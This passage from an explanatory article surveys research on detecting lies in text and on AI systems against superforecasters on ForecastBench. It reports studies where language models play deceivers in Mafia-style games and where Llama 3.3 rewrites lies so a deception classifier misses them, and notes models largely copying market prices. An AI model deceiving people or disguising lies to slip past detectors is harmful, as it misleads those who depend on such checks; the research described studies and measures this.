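Kao takes this as a sign that models deceive better than people do. That may be so, but the transcripts could also have been harder to judge for reasons unrelated to skill. If GPT-4o's honest and dishonest players all wrote in the same polite, even style, any judge would have had less to notice. The experiment also had no human judges, so it can't show whether people would have identified the mafia more often than GPT-4 Turbo did.

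Researchers are still developing such tests. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025) uses a small version of Mafia in which models play the deceiver, the detector and a player with information to disclose. *AVCORP* (2026) provides dialogue from a similar game, Avalon, for training detectors. Winning such a game differs from judging a suspect because players know that someone is lying, and usually how many people are, whereas an interviewer may be facing an honest person.

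Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are the newest models in these experiments, and there seem to be no published results for the strongest models of late 2026. More capable models might not be much better at judging isolated statements, because a statement may contain no reliable sign that it is a lie. Greater ability could help more in an investigation, where a model could search records, compare witnesses' accounts and decide what to ask next. A fair test would give a model and an experienced detective the same evidence and let each of them question the same mixture of liars and honest people.

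## Lie detectors trained on text, and how people use them

The models in the previous section had no special training in lie detection. Researchers have also spent 25 years building classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples to tell true statements from lies. These usually do better than people on the kind of statement they were trained on, but may do no better than guessing on other kinds.

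### How a classifier learns to spot lies

Researchers start by collecting statements and labeling each one true or false. They might ask some people to describe a real holiday and others to invent one.

Software then turns each statement into numbers. The simplest programs count words. Others count features drawn from theories of lying, such as place names or words about reasoning. Newer ones use embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that "hotel" and "inn" get similar lists.

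In training, the program looks for a rule that connects the numbers to the labels. A very small classifier (invented here) might calculate

*z* = 0.5 − 0.4 × (places and times mentioned) + 0.3 × (reasoning words)

and turn *z* into a probability that the statement is a lie with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A statement with four places or times and one reasoning word has a *z* of −0.8 and a 31% probability of being a lie. A statement with one place and three reasoning words has a *z* of 1.0 and a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the three numbers in the rule until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Researchers can also fine-tune a language model, which means continuing its training on the labeled statements. This adjusts millions of numbers instead of three.

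The last step is to test the classifier on statements it hasn't seen, since it might have memorized the ones it has. In cross-validation, researchers divide the statements into, say, ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. The test statements still come from the same task as the training statements.

### What 25 years of classifiers achieved

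In their 2026 review, Loconte and colleagues pooled results from 3,653 classifiers and 97 datasets. The classifiers' average accuracy was 74.4% (interval 71.2% to 77.4%) after adjustment to a setting where half the statements are lies. Unaided people average about 54%.

The researchers also estimated how much various choices changed accuracy, after adjusting for the other choices:

| Choice | Change in accuracy |
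|---|---|
| Word counts instead of theory-based and similar language features | +3.1 points |
| Embeddings instead of those features | +1.5 points |
| Transformer models such as BERT instead of simple statistical models | +3.5 points |
| Large language models instead of simple statistical models | −1.2 points |
| Testing on a different dataset | −4.7 points |
| Data from online experiments instead of offline ones | +18.5 points |

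Word counts did slightly better than embeddings, which are far more sophisticated. BERT, an early language model from Google, and its relatives did somewhat better than simple statistics, probably because researchers usually fine-tuned them. Researchers mostly just prompted the large language models, as in the experiments in the previous section. The result for large models comes from only 12 reports, and the review's literature search ended in March 2025. It is therefore decent evidence that size alone didn't help, but we can learn little from it about what fine-tuning one of today's strongest models would achieve.

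The source of the data mattered much more than the type of model. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online experiments produce larger training sets, which lead to better classifiers. Differences between the tasks may also explain part of the gap.

### Classifiers against trained judges

Classifiers and people usually judge different statements, so comparing their average accuracy isn't quite fair. Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues*, gave both the same 62 transcripts of interviews in Italian about a holiday. Thirty of the holidays were invented.

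| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 120 people without training | 54.7% |
| 36 "expert" judges with a checklist | 59.4% |
| Best classifier using the experts' checklist scores | 57.9% |
| Best classifier using features from two theories of lying | 69.4% |
| Best classifier using 20 features chosen by software | 77.3% |

(The paper's results section gives the first figure as 54.1%.)

The expert group had limited expertise. It consisted of 19 psychology students and 17 practitioners, including psychologists and lawyers, and only five of the 36 worked in forensic psychology. They all watched a video lesson on reality monitoring, a checklist based on the idea that real memories contain more details about sensations, places and times than invented ones. They did not do clearly better than guessing, or than the untrained judges.

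The researchers tested whether the experts had used the checklist badly or the checklist itself was at fault. They trained classifiers on the experts' own scores. If the experts' only problem had been combining the scores into a verdict, the classifiers should have beaten them. The best classifier was right 57.9% of the time. Other classifiers, trained on software-generated scores for five of the eight items, reached 57.1%. The checklist was probably of little use for these interviews, even though it averages about 70% accuracy in other research.

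The 77.3% figure is less reliable than it looks. Each round of testing used only about six of the 62 interviews, and accuracy varied widely between rounds. The figure was also the best result from four types of classifier, one of which scored 53.5% with the same features. The researchers seem to have used all the interviews to choose the 20 features from an original 128, before setting any interviews aside for testing. In a sample this small, some features will match the labels by chance, and choosing features this way lets those chance matches raise the score.

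People may also detect lies better with a simpler instruction. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which untrained people rated only how detailed a statement was. Their ratings separated truths from lies with 65% to 70% accuracy, compared with 50% to 52% for direct judgments of honesty. If that holds generally, classifiers have a much smaller lead over people who use a good rule than over people who rely on intuition.

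### Whether there is a ceiling

Loconte and colleagues infer from their review that lie detection from words has an accuracy ceiling of 70–75%. Their main reason is that different methods reach about the same figure. People who score statements by hand against a checklist reach about 70% in earlier meta-analyses. Interviews that make lying mentally harder reach 71%, compared with 56% for standard interviews. Better software hasn't raised classifiers' accuracy much above this range, perhaps because a statement's wording doesn't contain much more information about whether it is true.

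But the best classifiers can beat the 74.4% average, which includes weak ones because researchers often train a simple classifier only as a baseline for their main one. The agreement with hand scoring is also weaker evidence than it seems. Loconte and colleagues note that researchers often tested hand-scoring methods on small samples and on the same statements they had used to set the scoring rules, which inflates accuracy.

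Wrong labels could hide a good deal of skill. Suppose a classifier is right about a share *a* of statements, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random. It will agree with the labels when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If the classifier is really 85% accurate and 15% of the labels are wrong, it will appear to be right 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of the time. So an excellent lie detector could score the review's average if enough labels were wrong.

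The review gives some reason to doubt that this is the main explanation. Classifiers did 5.2 points worse on labels inferred from something like a court's decision than on fully checkable labels, as we would expect if wrong labels make them look less accurate than they are. But they did 5.7 points better than on fully checkable labels when researchers had told people to lie and trusted them to do it. Making every label checkable might therefore lower the average. The comparison is rough, because only 21 of the reports in the pooled analysis had fully checkable labels, and those reports may have used harder tasks.

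Other flaws in the data make classifiers look better than they are. About a quarter of all reports used the hotel reviews discussed earlier, whose genuine and fake examples came from different groups of writers. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that data collection flaws like this one explain most of the reported success. To avoid them, the researchers collected arguments in German and English and labeled each one by whether the writer believed it, regardless of the facts.

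The ceiling therefore fairly describes what current methods achieve on current data, but it is poor evidence of a natural limit. Loconte and colleagues say only that "current research conventions" are unlikely to raise it. They propose pooling the existing datasets into one large multilingual collection and training a general model of deception on it.

### Familiar and unfamiliar lies

A general lie detector would need to find signs of lying that hold across subjects. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models* (2023), Loconte, Russo and colleagues looked for such signs with FLAN-T5, an open language model from Google. They used 2,500 opinions on subjects such as abortion, 5,506 stories about real or imagined experiences, and 1,640 descriptions of plans. They fine-tuned the model on all three types in one test, and in another they fine-tuned it on two types and tested it on the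 third.

| Type of statement | Simple word-count classifier | FLAN-T5 trained on all three types | FLAN-T5 trained on the other two types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions | 76.2% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| Memories | 57.6% | 79.9% | 54.2% |
| Plans | 67.1% | 72.3% | 55.7% |

Overall, the model was right 79.3% of the time on familiar types of statement, but on unfamiliar types it did about as well as an untrained person. Compared with counting words, fine-tuning a language model improved accuracy a lot on memories, which were the longest texts, but by only five or six percentage points on the other two types.

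The skill may not have carried over because the signs of lying differed between types of statement. True opinions averaged 67 words and false ones 51, so a classifier could learn that liars write less. That rule would mislead it on plans, where false statements averaged 54 words and true ones 47. Concrete words were a sign of truth in plans but of lying in opinions, perhaps because people who really hold a view on abortion reason about it in the abstract.

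This drop is much larger than the average loss of 4.7 points that the review found when researchers tested classifiers on a different dataset. Some of those datasets probably contained similar material, such as another set of reviews, whereas the FLAN-T5 test used a different kind of lie. An insurer with thousands of checked claims might train a useful classifier for new claims of the same type, but that classifier would be a poor choice for judging asylum interviews.

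### Screening 10,000 people

The European border agency Frontex has already run pilot tests of lie-detection algorithms on asylum seekers, according to *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024).

Suppose an agency screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom are lying, with a classifier that correctly identifies 75% of liars and 75% of honest people. That accuracy is roughly the average in the review, and it assumes that the classifier was trained on many similar statements.

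| | Flagged as lying | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 liars | 75 | 25 |
| 9,900 honest people | 2,475 | 7,425 |

The classifier flags 75 liars and 2,475 honest people, so only 2.9% of the people it flags are lying. For half of the people it flags to be liars, it could flag no more than 75 honest people, which means classifying more than 99% of honest people correctly.

A flag does provide some information. The detector flags 75% of liars and 25% of honest people, so a flag triples the odds that someone is lying, from 1:99 to 3:99. An agency that investigated everyone flagged would find one liar in every 34 people, instead of one in every 100. That could be worthwhile if the follow-up is easy and harmless, such as checking a document. If an investigator already has good reason to think the odds are even, a flag raises the probability of lying from 50% to 75%, which is much more useful but still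 far from proof.

The agency could instead flag only people with very high scores, but it would then miss more liars, though it would accuse fewer honest people. Training a classifier on data where lies are rare doesn't solve the problem either. Loconte and colleagues estimate that when 90% of the statements in a dataset have the same label, classifiers average 83.6% accuracy, which is lower than the 90% a program would score by always choosing the more common label.

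### When people can ask for a verdict

Most proposals for using lie detectors leave the decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the machine's mistakes. Von Schenk and colleagues tested how people use a detector's verdicts. They asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement each about their weekend plans, and promised £2 to writers whose lie a later judge believed. They then fine-tuned BERT on the statements that passed quality checks. The model was right 66.9% of the time, but it tended to label statements as lies, correctly identifying 81% of the lies and only 53% of the true statements.

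Another 2,040 people each judged a single statement and earned £0.50 if they were right. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. One group judged without the algorithm, and another always saw its verdict. The other two groups could buy the verdict for £0.05, but in one of them the researchers refunded the buyers and didn't show them the verdict.

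| Group | Accused the writer | Were right |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 19.2% | 46.5% |
| Asked for the verdict but didn't get it | 28.1% | 48.8% |
| Always saw the verdict | 30.4% | 56.5% |
| Could buy the verdict: bought it | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| Could buy the verdict: didn't buy it | 19.7% | 47.4% |

Without help, people made few accusations even though half the statements were lies. When they could buy the algorithm's verdict, only 31% did, but they followed it 88% of the time. When the verdict was that the statement was a lie, 85% of buyers accused the writer, compared with 40% of people who saw the same verdict without asking for it.

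Buyers might have been more suspicious to begin with, so the researchers included a group whose members could ask for a verdict but never got one. In that group, people who asked made accusations somewhat more often than those who didn't (28% against 21%), a difference that could have been chance. It is also much too small to explain an accusation rate of 58%, so most of the increase came from seeing the verdict.

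People were more likely to pay for the algorithm's verdict if they thought it was better than the average person, or better than themselves. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people who wouldn't have asked for the verdict ignored it when they saw it anyway. They calculate that if 30% of people accuse at the buyers' rate of about 60%, and the other 70% accuse at the usual rate of 20%, the overall rate is 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 20 = 32%, close to the 30.4% in the group that always saw the verdict. Other mixtures would give the same total, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

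The algorithm was not nearly accurate enough to justify the buyers' confidence in it. In the group that could buy its verdict, just over half of the accusations were right. People didn't know how accurate the algorithm was, so they had to guess how much to trust it.

### When people see a confident accusation

One possible remedy is to tell people how accurate the algorithm is. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte and colleagues showed 373 people statements about experiences such as car accidents and surgery, each with a verdict from an AI. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could control its accuracy. They told some people it was 89% accurate and others 54%, and made its verdicts correct at those rates. Each verdict appeared on a slider from certain lie to certain truth, and people gave their own answer on the same scale.

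When the AI classified a statement as a lie, people rated it as more truthful than the AI had, and the gap was larger when the AI was more confident. With the accurate AI, the gap was about 17 points on a 100-point scale. When that AI classified a statement as true, people rated it only about three points closer to the deceptive end than the AI had.

Some of this is a result of the scale. Someone who sees a verdict of "almost certainly a lie" and answers "probably a lie" has moved a long way from the verdict but still agrees that the statement is a lie. A cautious person has less room to move toward the middle when the verdict is already close to it. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that people are more willing to believe an uncertain accusation than a confident one.

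The harm to accuracy is clearer. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen true statement is rated more truthful than a randomly chosen lie. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The accurate AI scored 0.90 alone, but people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. Softened answers alone can't explain so large a drop, so some people must have reversed correct verdicts. With the poor AI, people scored 0.57 and the AI 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

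Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere that had a similar result. The classifier alone was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it.

### Why the two experiments differ

People seem to accept a machine's accusations in one experiment and reject them in the other, but much of this conflict disappears when we compare people who were shown the verdict whether or not they wanted it. That includes everyone in the experiment by Loconte and colleagues. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, 60% of the people in this position also rejected the algorithm's accusations. People tended to accept the accusations only when they had chosen to see the verdict and paid for it.

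The experiment with the fictitious AI also had no comparison group that judged without the AI. People could have rejected many of its accusations and still accused more often than they would have alone, as happened in the weekend-plans experiment.

Other differences could matter too. Von Schenk and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no accusation with money at stake, while Loconte and colleagues used a slider, offered no reward for accuracy and gave the writers nothing to lose. Only Loconte and colleagues revealed the AI's accuracy and confidence. They suggest that this information discourages people from following the AI blindly, but no experiment has varied it among people who can choose whether to ask for the AI's verdict. People who thought they were better than the AI also moved further from its verdicts, so overconfidence may be part of the reason.

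How an organization's staff use a lie detector could matter as much as the information it provides. Investigators who choose to consult one may follow it even when it is mediocre, while those who have to look at its verdict on every case may overrule it even when it is good. In both experiments, members of the public judged strangers for a few minutes, so trained investigators who use the tool daily might behave differently.

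### Rewriting a lie to get past the detector

A liar can also change the text before anyone judges it. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) tested whether people or a language model could reverse a classifier's verdict by rewriting a statement without changing its meaning. The classifier was 78% accurate, and the researchers used only statements that it had judged correctly and confidently. People and the open model Llama 3.3 had up to ten attempts per statement.

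| Goal | Success rate for people | Success rate for Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie pass as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true statement look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The language model was far better than people at disguising lies, but it could hardly ever make the truth look deceptive. Even an ordinary paraphrase, with no mention of lying in the instructions, got 35.4% of the lies past the classifier on the first attempt. Some lies might therefore escape detection because someone had translated or summarized them.

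The high success rate doesn't mean that the rewritten lies would convince people, because they were tested against only one classifier. People and the model also saw the classifier's verdict after every attempt, which a real screening system might not reveal. But the paraphrase result didn't depend on this feedback, and it is troubling for any organization that accepts written statements. The classifier would rarely flag honest people who tidied up their text with a chatbot, but it would miss many liars who did the same.

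Kleinberg and colleagues compared human and machine judges in 2025, using lies that GPT-4 had rewritten. When the lies were rewritten to fool them, both people and classifiers did no better than chance. When the lies were rewritten to fool people, classifiers were still right 63% to 78% of the time. People who rated only the level of detail also stayed above chance when the lies were rewritten to fool classifiers. An organization that used both would therefore be harder to fool with a single rewrite, provided the person judged the statement before seeing the classifier's verdict.

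## Language models against superforecasters on ForecastBench

Researchers who test lie detectors often can't be sure which statements were lies. Forecasts are easier to check, because everyone can eventually see whether the event happened. But a test on past events measures forecasting only if the model doesn't already know the outcome, which is hard to guarantee.

A model may have learned a question's outcome in training. Researchers try to prevent this by asking only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. Karger and colleagues point out that this date is usually an estimate, and that developers may add newer information in later stages of training.

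A model that can search the web may also find the answer there. Suppose researchers ask whether a minister will resign by March and let the model read only pages published before February. A profile published in January but edited in April may mention "the former minister". Search engines also misdate pages. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, lists Google's faulty dates as a plausible source of leaks in one earlier test.

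ForecastBench avoids both problems by using only questions about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock, has run this benchmark since 2024.

### Questions from databases and from prediction markets

Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates with data from sources such as Yahoo! Finance and ACLED, a database of political conflict. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gives the example, from September 2025, of whether riots in the Philippines over a 30-day period would exceed their average for the previous year. The other half are market questions from the platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

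Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The outcomes for the nearest dates are known first, so the scores so far depend mostly on short-range forecasts.

On the main leaderboard, developers can use any software or tools. With each market question, forecasters also receive the market price from ten days before the deadline. A separate baseline leaderboard covers models without tools or prices. The overall score gives market and dataset questions equal weight, so the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions together count as much as their 521 dataset questions.

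### Adjusting for difficulty

The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024, and today's systems are answering different ones. A Brier score depends on how hard the questions were, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty before comparing the two groups.

For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due. A forecaster who does as well as the price gets zero, and a negative score means the forecaster did better.

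Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill together, using two-way fixed effects. Suppose a model answers one set of questions in 2024 and another in 2025, and its Brier score is 0.02 worse on the second set. If its skill hasn't changed, the second set was 0.02 harder, and the scores of everyone who answered it should be adjusted to compensate. Models that answered more than one set make it possible to compare superforecasters with systems that never answered the same questions.

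The method's weak point is its assumption that a model's skill stays the same over time. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so the model may do worse on later questions even if they are no harder. The method would then overestimate the difficulty of those questions and overrate newer systems. To limit this, the institute excludes models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff.

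In March 2026, the institute also changed the scale on its leaderboard. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define the new measure as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Perfect foresight scores 100, and always answering 50% scores 50.

The superforecasters' score on market questions in August 2026 shows how the adjustment and the index fit together. The figures come from Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data:

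1. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830, and the market price scored 0.1003 on the same questions. The difference is −0.0173.
2. Adding the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596.
3. The square root of 0.0596 is 0.244, and (1 − 0.244) × 100 = 75.6.

An index of 75.6 is the score a forecaster would get by giving a 75.6% chance to everything that happened and a 24.4% chance to everything that didn't. It is not the percentage of questions the forecaster got right.

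Because of the second step, a forecaster's index can change even when their forecasts don't. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market price hadn't changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which lowered everyone's index. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same day's leaderboard.

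Unlike the Brier score, the index can also reward exaggeration when it is calculated on a single question. If an event has an 80% chance of happening, a forecaster who honestly says 80% would average an index of 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68, while one who says 100% would average 80. The Forecasting Research Institute had mistakenly said that the index always rewards honesty, and corrected this after a reader objected. The error doesn't affect the leaderboard's ranking, because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting the average to the index.

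### From a clear lead to a statistical tie

The institute collected forecasts on a shared set of 200 questions from 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public. It assigned each superforecaster 20 questions and let them answer more. The median forecast on each question was the group's answer.

In the first results, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, against 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model. The superforecasters' lead was far too large to be due to chance. Giving the models recent news didn't help. They did especially badly on questions that combined two events, such as whether the stock market would reach a record high and the US would enter a recession. The best model scored 0.130 on these questions. The researchers estimated that superforecasters would have scored 0.076 by multiplying their probabilities for the separate events.

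As of October 2025, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. Bastani and colleagues estimated that models were improving by about 0.016 a year and projected that they would match the superforecasters in November 2026. In July 2026, the institute announced that several systems had probably done so.

| Date of results | Superforecasters | Best AI system | Gap |
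|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 69.0 | 65.1 | 3.9 |
| October 2025 | 71.5 | 68.2 | 3.3 |
| March 2026 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 2.7 |
| September 2026 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 0.1 |

(All figures are on the Brier Index. The first two rows are conversions from Brier scores, and the first has no difficulty adjustment.)

The September figures are from Harford (2026), *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, which also gives scores of 62.8 for the public and just over 61 for models without special tuning. The leading systems therefore score well above a basic chatbot.

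### How the leading systems work

In July 2026, the top system came from the company Cassi AI, with systems from xAI and Google DeepMind close behind. Cassi uses a scaffold, software that directs one or more models through a series of steps. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe an early 2026 version:

1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones and writes search queries.
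2. It searches the web and keeps results that are relevant and recent.
3. Several models make forecasts. In this version they were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and produces a single forecast.
5. On market questions, the system compares this forecast with the market price. If they are far apart, a model reviews the forecast and can change it.

The last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. At the time, the system was 0.017 behind the superforecasters, so without this step it would have been about 0.027 behind. Cassi later refined how the system gathers and organizes information but kept the same general design.

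xAI's method was much simpler. It gave an early version of Grok 4.20 the question, web search and a tool for running code, then averaged eight forecasts. In early 2026 this did as well as Cassi's longer process.

Averaging forecasts helps because errors in different directions partly cancel. Suppose two models give an event probabilities of 60% and 90%, which average 75%. If the event happens, the squared errors of the two forecasts are 0.16 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.085, while the squared error of the 75% forecast is 0.0625. If it doesn't happen, the mean is 0.585 and the 75% forecast's squared error is 0.5625. Averaging reduces the squared error by 0.0225 in both cases. The reduction is larger when the forecasts disagree more, so averaging doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake.

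### What a p-value of 0.41 means

The Forecasting Research Institute reports a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time, so the gap is no reason to think that either is better.

But this doesn't prove that they are equal, and 0.41 isn't the probability that they are. A real difference may be too small to detect with the questions resolved so far. To show that two forecasters are practically equal, researchers would have to decide what range of differences is too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range. The institute claims only that the results fit parity better than they fit a lead for AI.

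The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16, so these results are also compatible with the systems equalling superforecasters, though a superforecaster lead is more plausible here. Cassi's score may slightly overstate its skill, because the top entry on a leaderboard with more than 200 others has probably benefited from luck as well as skill.

A p-value also doesn't account for errors in the difficulty adjustment. If the adjustment gives newer systems too much credit, the measured gap will be wrong no matter how many questions resolve.

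### The human forecasts from 2024

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment calls the comparison unfair because AI systems keep improving while the human score still dates from July 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but parts of its criticism are sound.

The comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, and the institute itself says that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The age of the human forecasts isn't a problem in itself. The superforecasters predicted events after July 2024 with the information available then, and nothing suggests that they have become much more accurate since, though some may now use AI.

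Some evidence suggests that the adjustment works. According to Dominus, the institute tested it on simulated data in which it knew each forecaster's true skill. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters happened to get market questions on which it was unusually easy to beat the price. Correcting for this changed their score by only 0.0006, in their favor. This is reassuring about market questions, but dataset questions rely on the longer chain of comparisons between models.

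Good Judgment also complains, in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, that the study didn't show superforecasters at their best. It says they had many questions and little time, with an average of about eight people per question. Even the company's basic paid projects use at least 16, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. It also says the participants worked largely alone, which is only partly true, because about halfway through the nine days the researchers let them see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions. Still, a well-organized team would probably have done better, so a model that matches the 2024 score probably doesn't match the best that superforecasters can do.

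A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results objected that the comparison favored the superforecasters. The institute had compared single models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, and a group's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. The objection is fair for GPT-4.5, but it applies less to the systems from Cassi and xAI, which also combine several forecasts.

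Developers also have an advantage that the superforecasters didn't, because they now know the templates and data sources for the dataset questions and can design their systems around them. This may help explain why 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in July 2026. That leaderboard covers only dataset questions, and its early results can change as more questions resolve. Four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but three had dropped below them by April.

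### Giving a model the questions from 2024

The hedge fund Bridgewater avoided the extrapolation by testing its AIA Forecaster on past ForecastBench questions that superforecasters had already answered. The system searches the news, makes several forecasts and uses a supervising model to reconcile them. Its Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecaster median.

This test has a different weakness. The questions had already resolved, so the system might have found some of the answers in its search results or training data. The difference of 0.003 is small enough that a few leaked answers could have produced it. If an event happened, a 60% forecast made without knowing the outcome would score 0.16, while a system that had found the answer could score close to 0. If this happened on only 2% of the questions, the average score would improve by about 0.003.

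*AI forecasting in 2026* therefore doesn't accept such results as proof that any bot matches a superforecaster, and recommends live tournaments instead.

### Copying the market price

A forecaster who receives the market price can do well by repeating it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 was doing nearly that in October 2025. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. GPT-4.5 led the models on market questions even though the benchmark included several newer ones.

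Good Judgment complains that the July 2026 announcement didn't address this problem. Dominus investigated it a few weeks later by comparing 527 entries with the market price on resolved questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

The correction matters because some entries will seem to beat the price by luck. Of the 527 entries, 90 were not clearly worse than the price on an uncorrected test. If none of those 90 were truly better or worse than the price, about two would still appear significantly better by chance, and exactly two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). With 527 tests, an entry that was the only one to pass the correction would have needed a p-value below about 0.0001.

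Dominus argues that these two should be examined separately, without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it already topped the same leaderboard. The evidence that Cassi's system can beat the price is therefore weaker than its p-value suggests.

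The analysis behind the figure of 442 used the market price on the day forecasts were due, but forecasters received a price that was ten days older and slightly less accurate. Copying the older price would have given an index of about 70.9 on market questions. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than that. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above 70.9, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it.

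The superforecasters also saw the market price, so access to it can't explain Cassi's lead over them. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Cassi and the superforecasters started from the same price and, as far as anyone can tell from the 57 questions the humans answered, improved on it by similar amounts.

Most models' forecasts were only slightly better than the market price, or were worse. When the institute ran its own basic models without the price, their typical index on market questions was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With the price, their typical index was 68.1, below the score for copying the price. These models had no scaffold, so the result doesn't show how Cassi's system would do without the price.

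Vaticinus Research (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. It estimates how much combining a forecast with the market price could improve on the price alone. The estimated improvement was near zero for leading models and did not increase with model size. For superforecasters, it was at least ten times as large. The superforecaster figure comes from a single round, and the analysis predates the July announcement.

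Bridgewater's results with the AIA Forecaster were more encouraging. The system was less accurate than prices on busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with those prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, which suggests that the forecasts contained information traders had missed.

A system that takes the market price into account is useful to someone who only wants the best available probability. But governments and companies often need forecasts on questions that no market covers. The dataset questions may be better evidence of how well models would do on those, because they have no market price to copy, though they also suit a model that can quickly look up past rates. A fairer test of judgment would give people and models the same market questions and withhold the price from both.

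### Predicting the Federal Reserve's decisions

In July 2026, the *Financial Times* compared an AI system, financial markets and superforecasters on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The newspaper ran the system on past decisions from November 2024 onward and limited what it could know at each point, to keep later information from leaking in. Good Judgment describes the test in detail.

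The AI system was about as accurate as the market, perhaps because it was largely following the market. According to its explanation for the April 2026 forecast, it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The *Financial Times* concluded that the system did not yet have the judgment to see where the market was wrong.

Superforecasters were on average 30% more accurate than interest-rate futures markets at predicting the Federal Reserve's rate decisions in 2024 and 2025, according to the newspaper's figures in Good Judgment's *Alternative data*. Before the September 2025 meeting, at which the Federal Reserve cut rates, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while futures prices implied a chance in the low 90s and the AI system's forecast had dipped below 90%.

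That example is weaker evidence than it sounds. The penalty for a 92% forecast is only 0.0064 when the event happens, so the superforecasters gained little by being certain, and their penalty would have been 1.0 if there had been no cut. The Federal Reserve has only eight scheduled meetings a year, so the AI system's test covered about 14 decisions. The superforecasters' longer record is more convincing, but it covers one narrow subject that they have practiced forecasting for years.

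Good Judgment also argues that an AI system anchored to market prices can't avoid following the market when it overreacts. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when traders wrongly concluded that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts. This is a fair criticism of a system that mostly follows the price, but developers don't have to build one that way. Cassi's system, for example, makes its own forecast before looking at the price.

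### Untested questions and a new human round

ForecastBench covers only yes-or-no questions, while many decisions depend on quantities, such as how far prices will rise, or on what would happen under a particular policy. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions in November 2026, and they were working on a new test.

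Good Judgment also says that models are poor at writing forecasting questions. In its trials, their questions relied on data that didn't exist and left it unclear what would count as a yes. A superforecaster's job can include deciding what to ask, which a leaderboard with ready-made questions doesn't measure.

The institute promised a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions about quantities. No results from that round seem to have appeared by early December. In a November article written after talking with people at the institute, Alexander still relied on the July announcement for the claim that AI had caught up.

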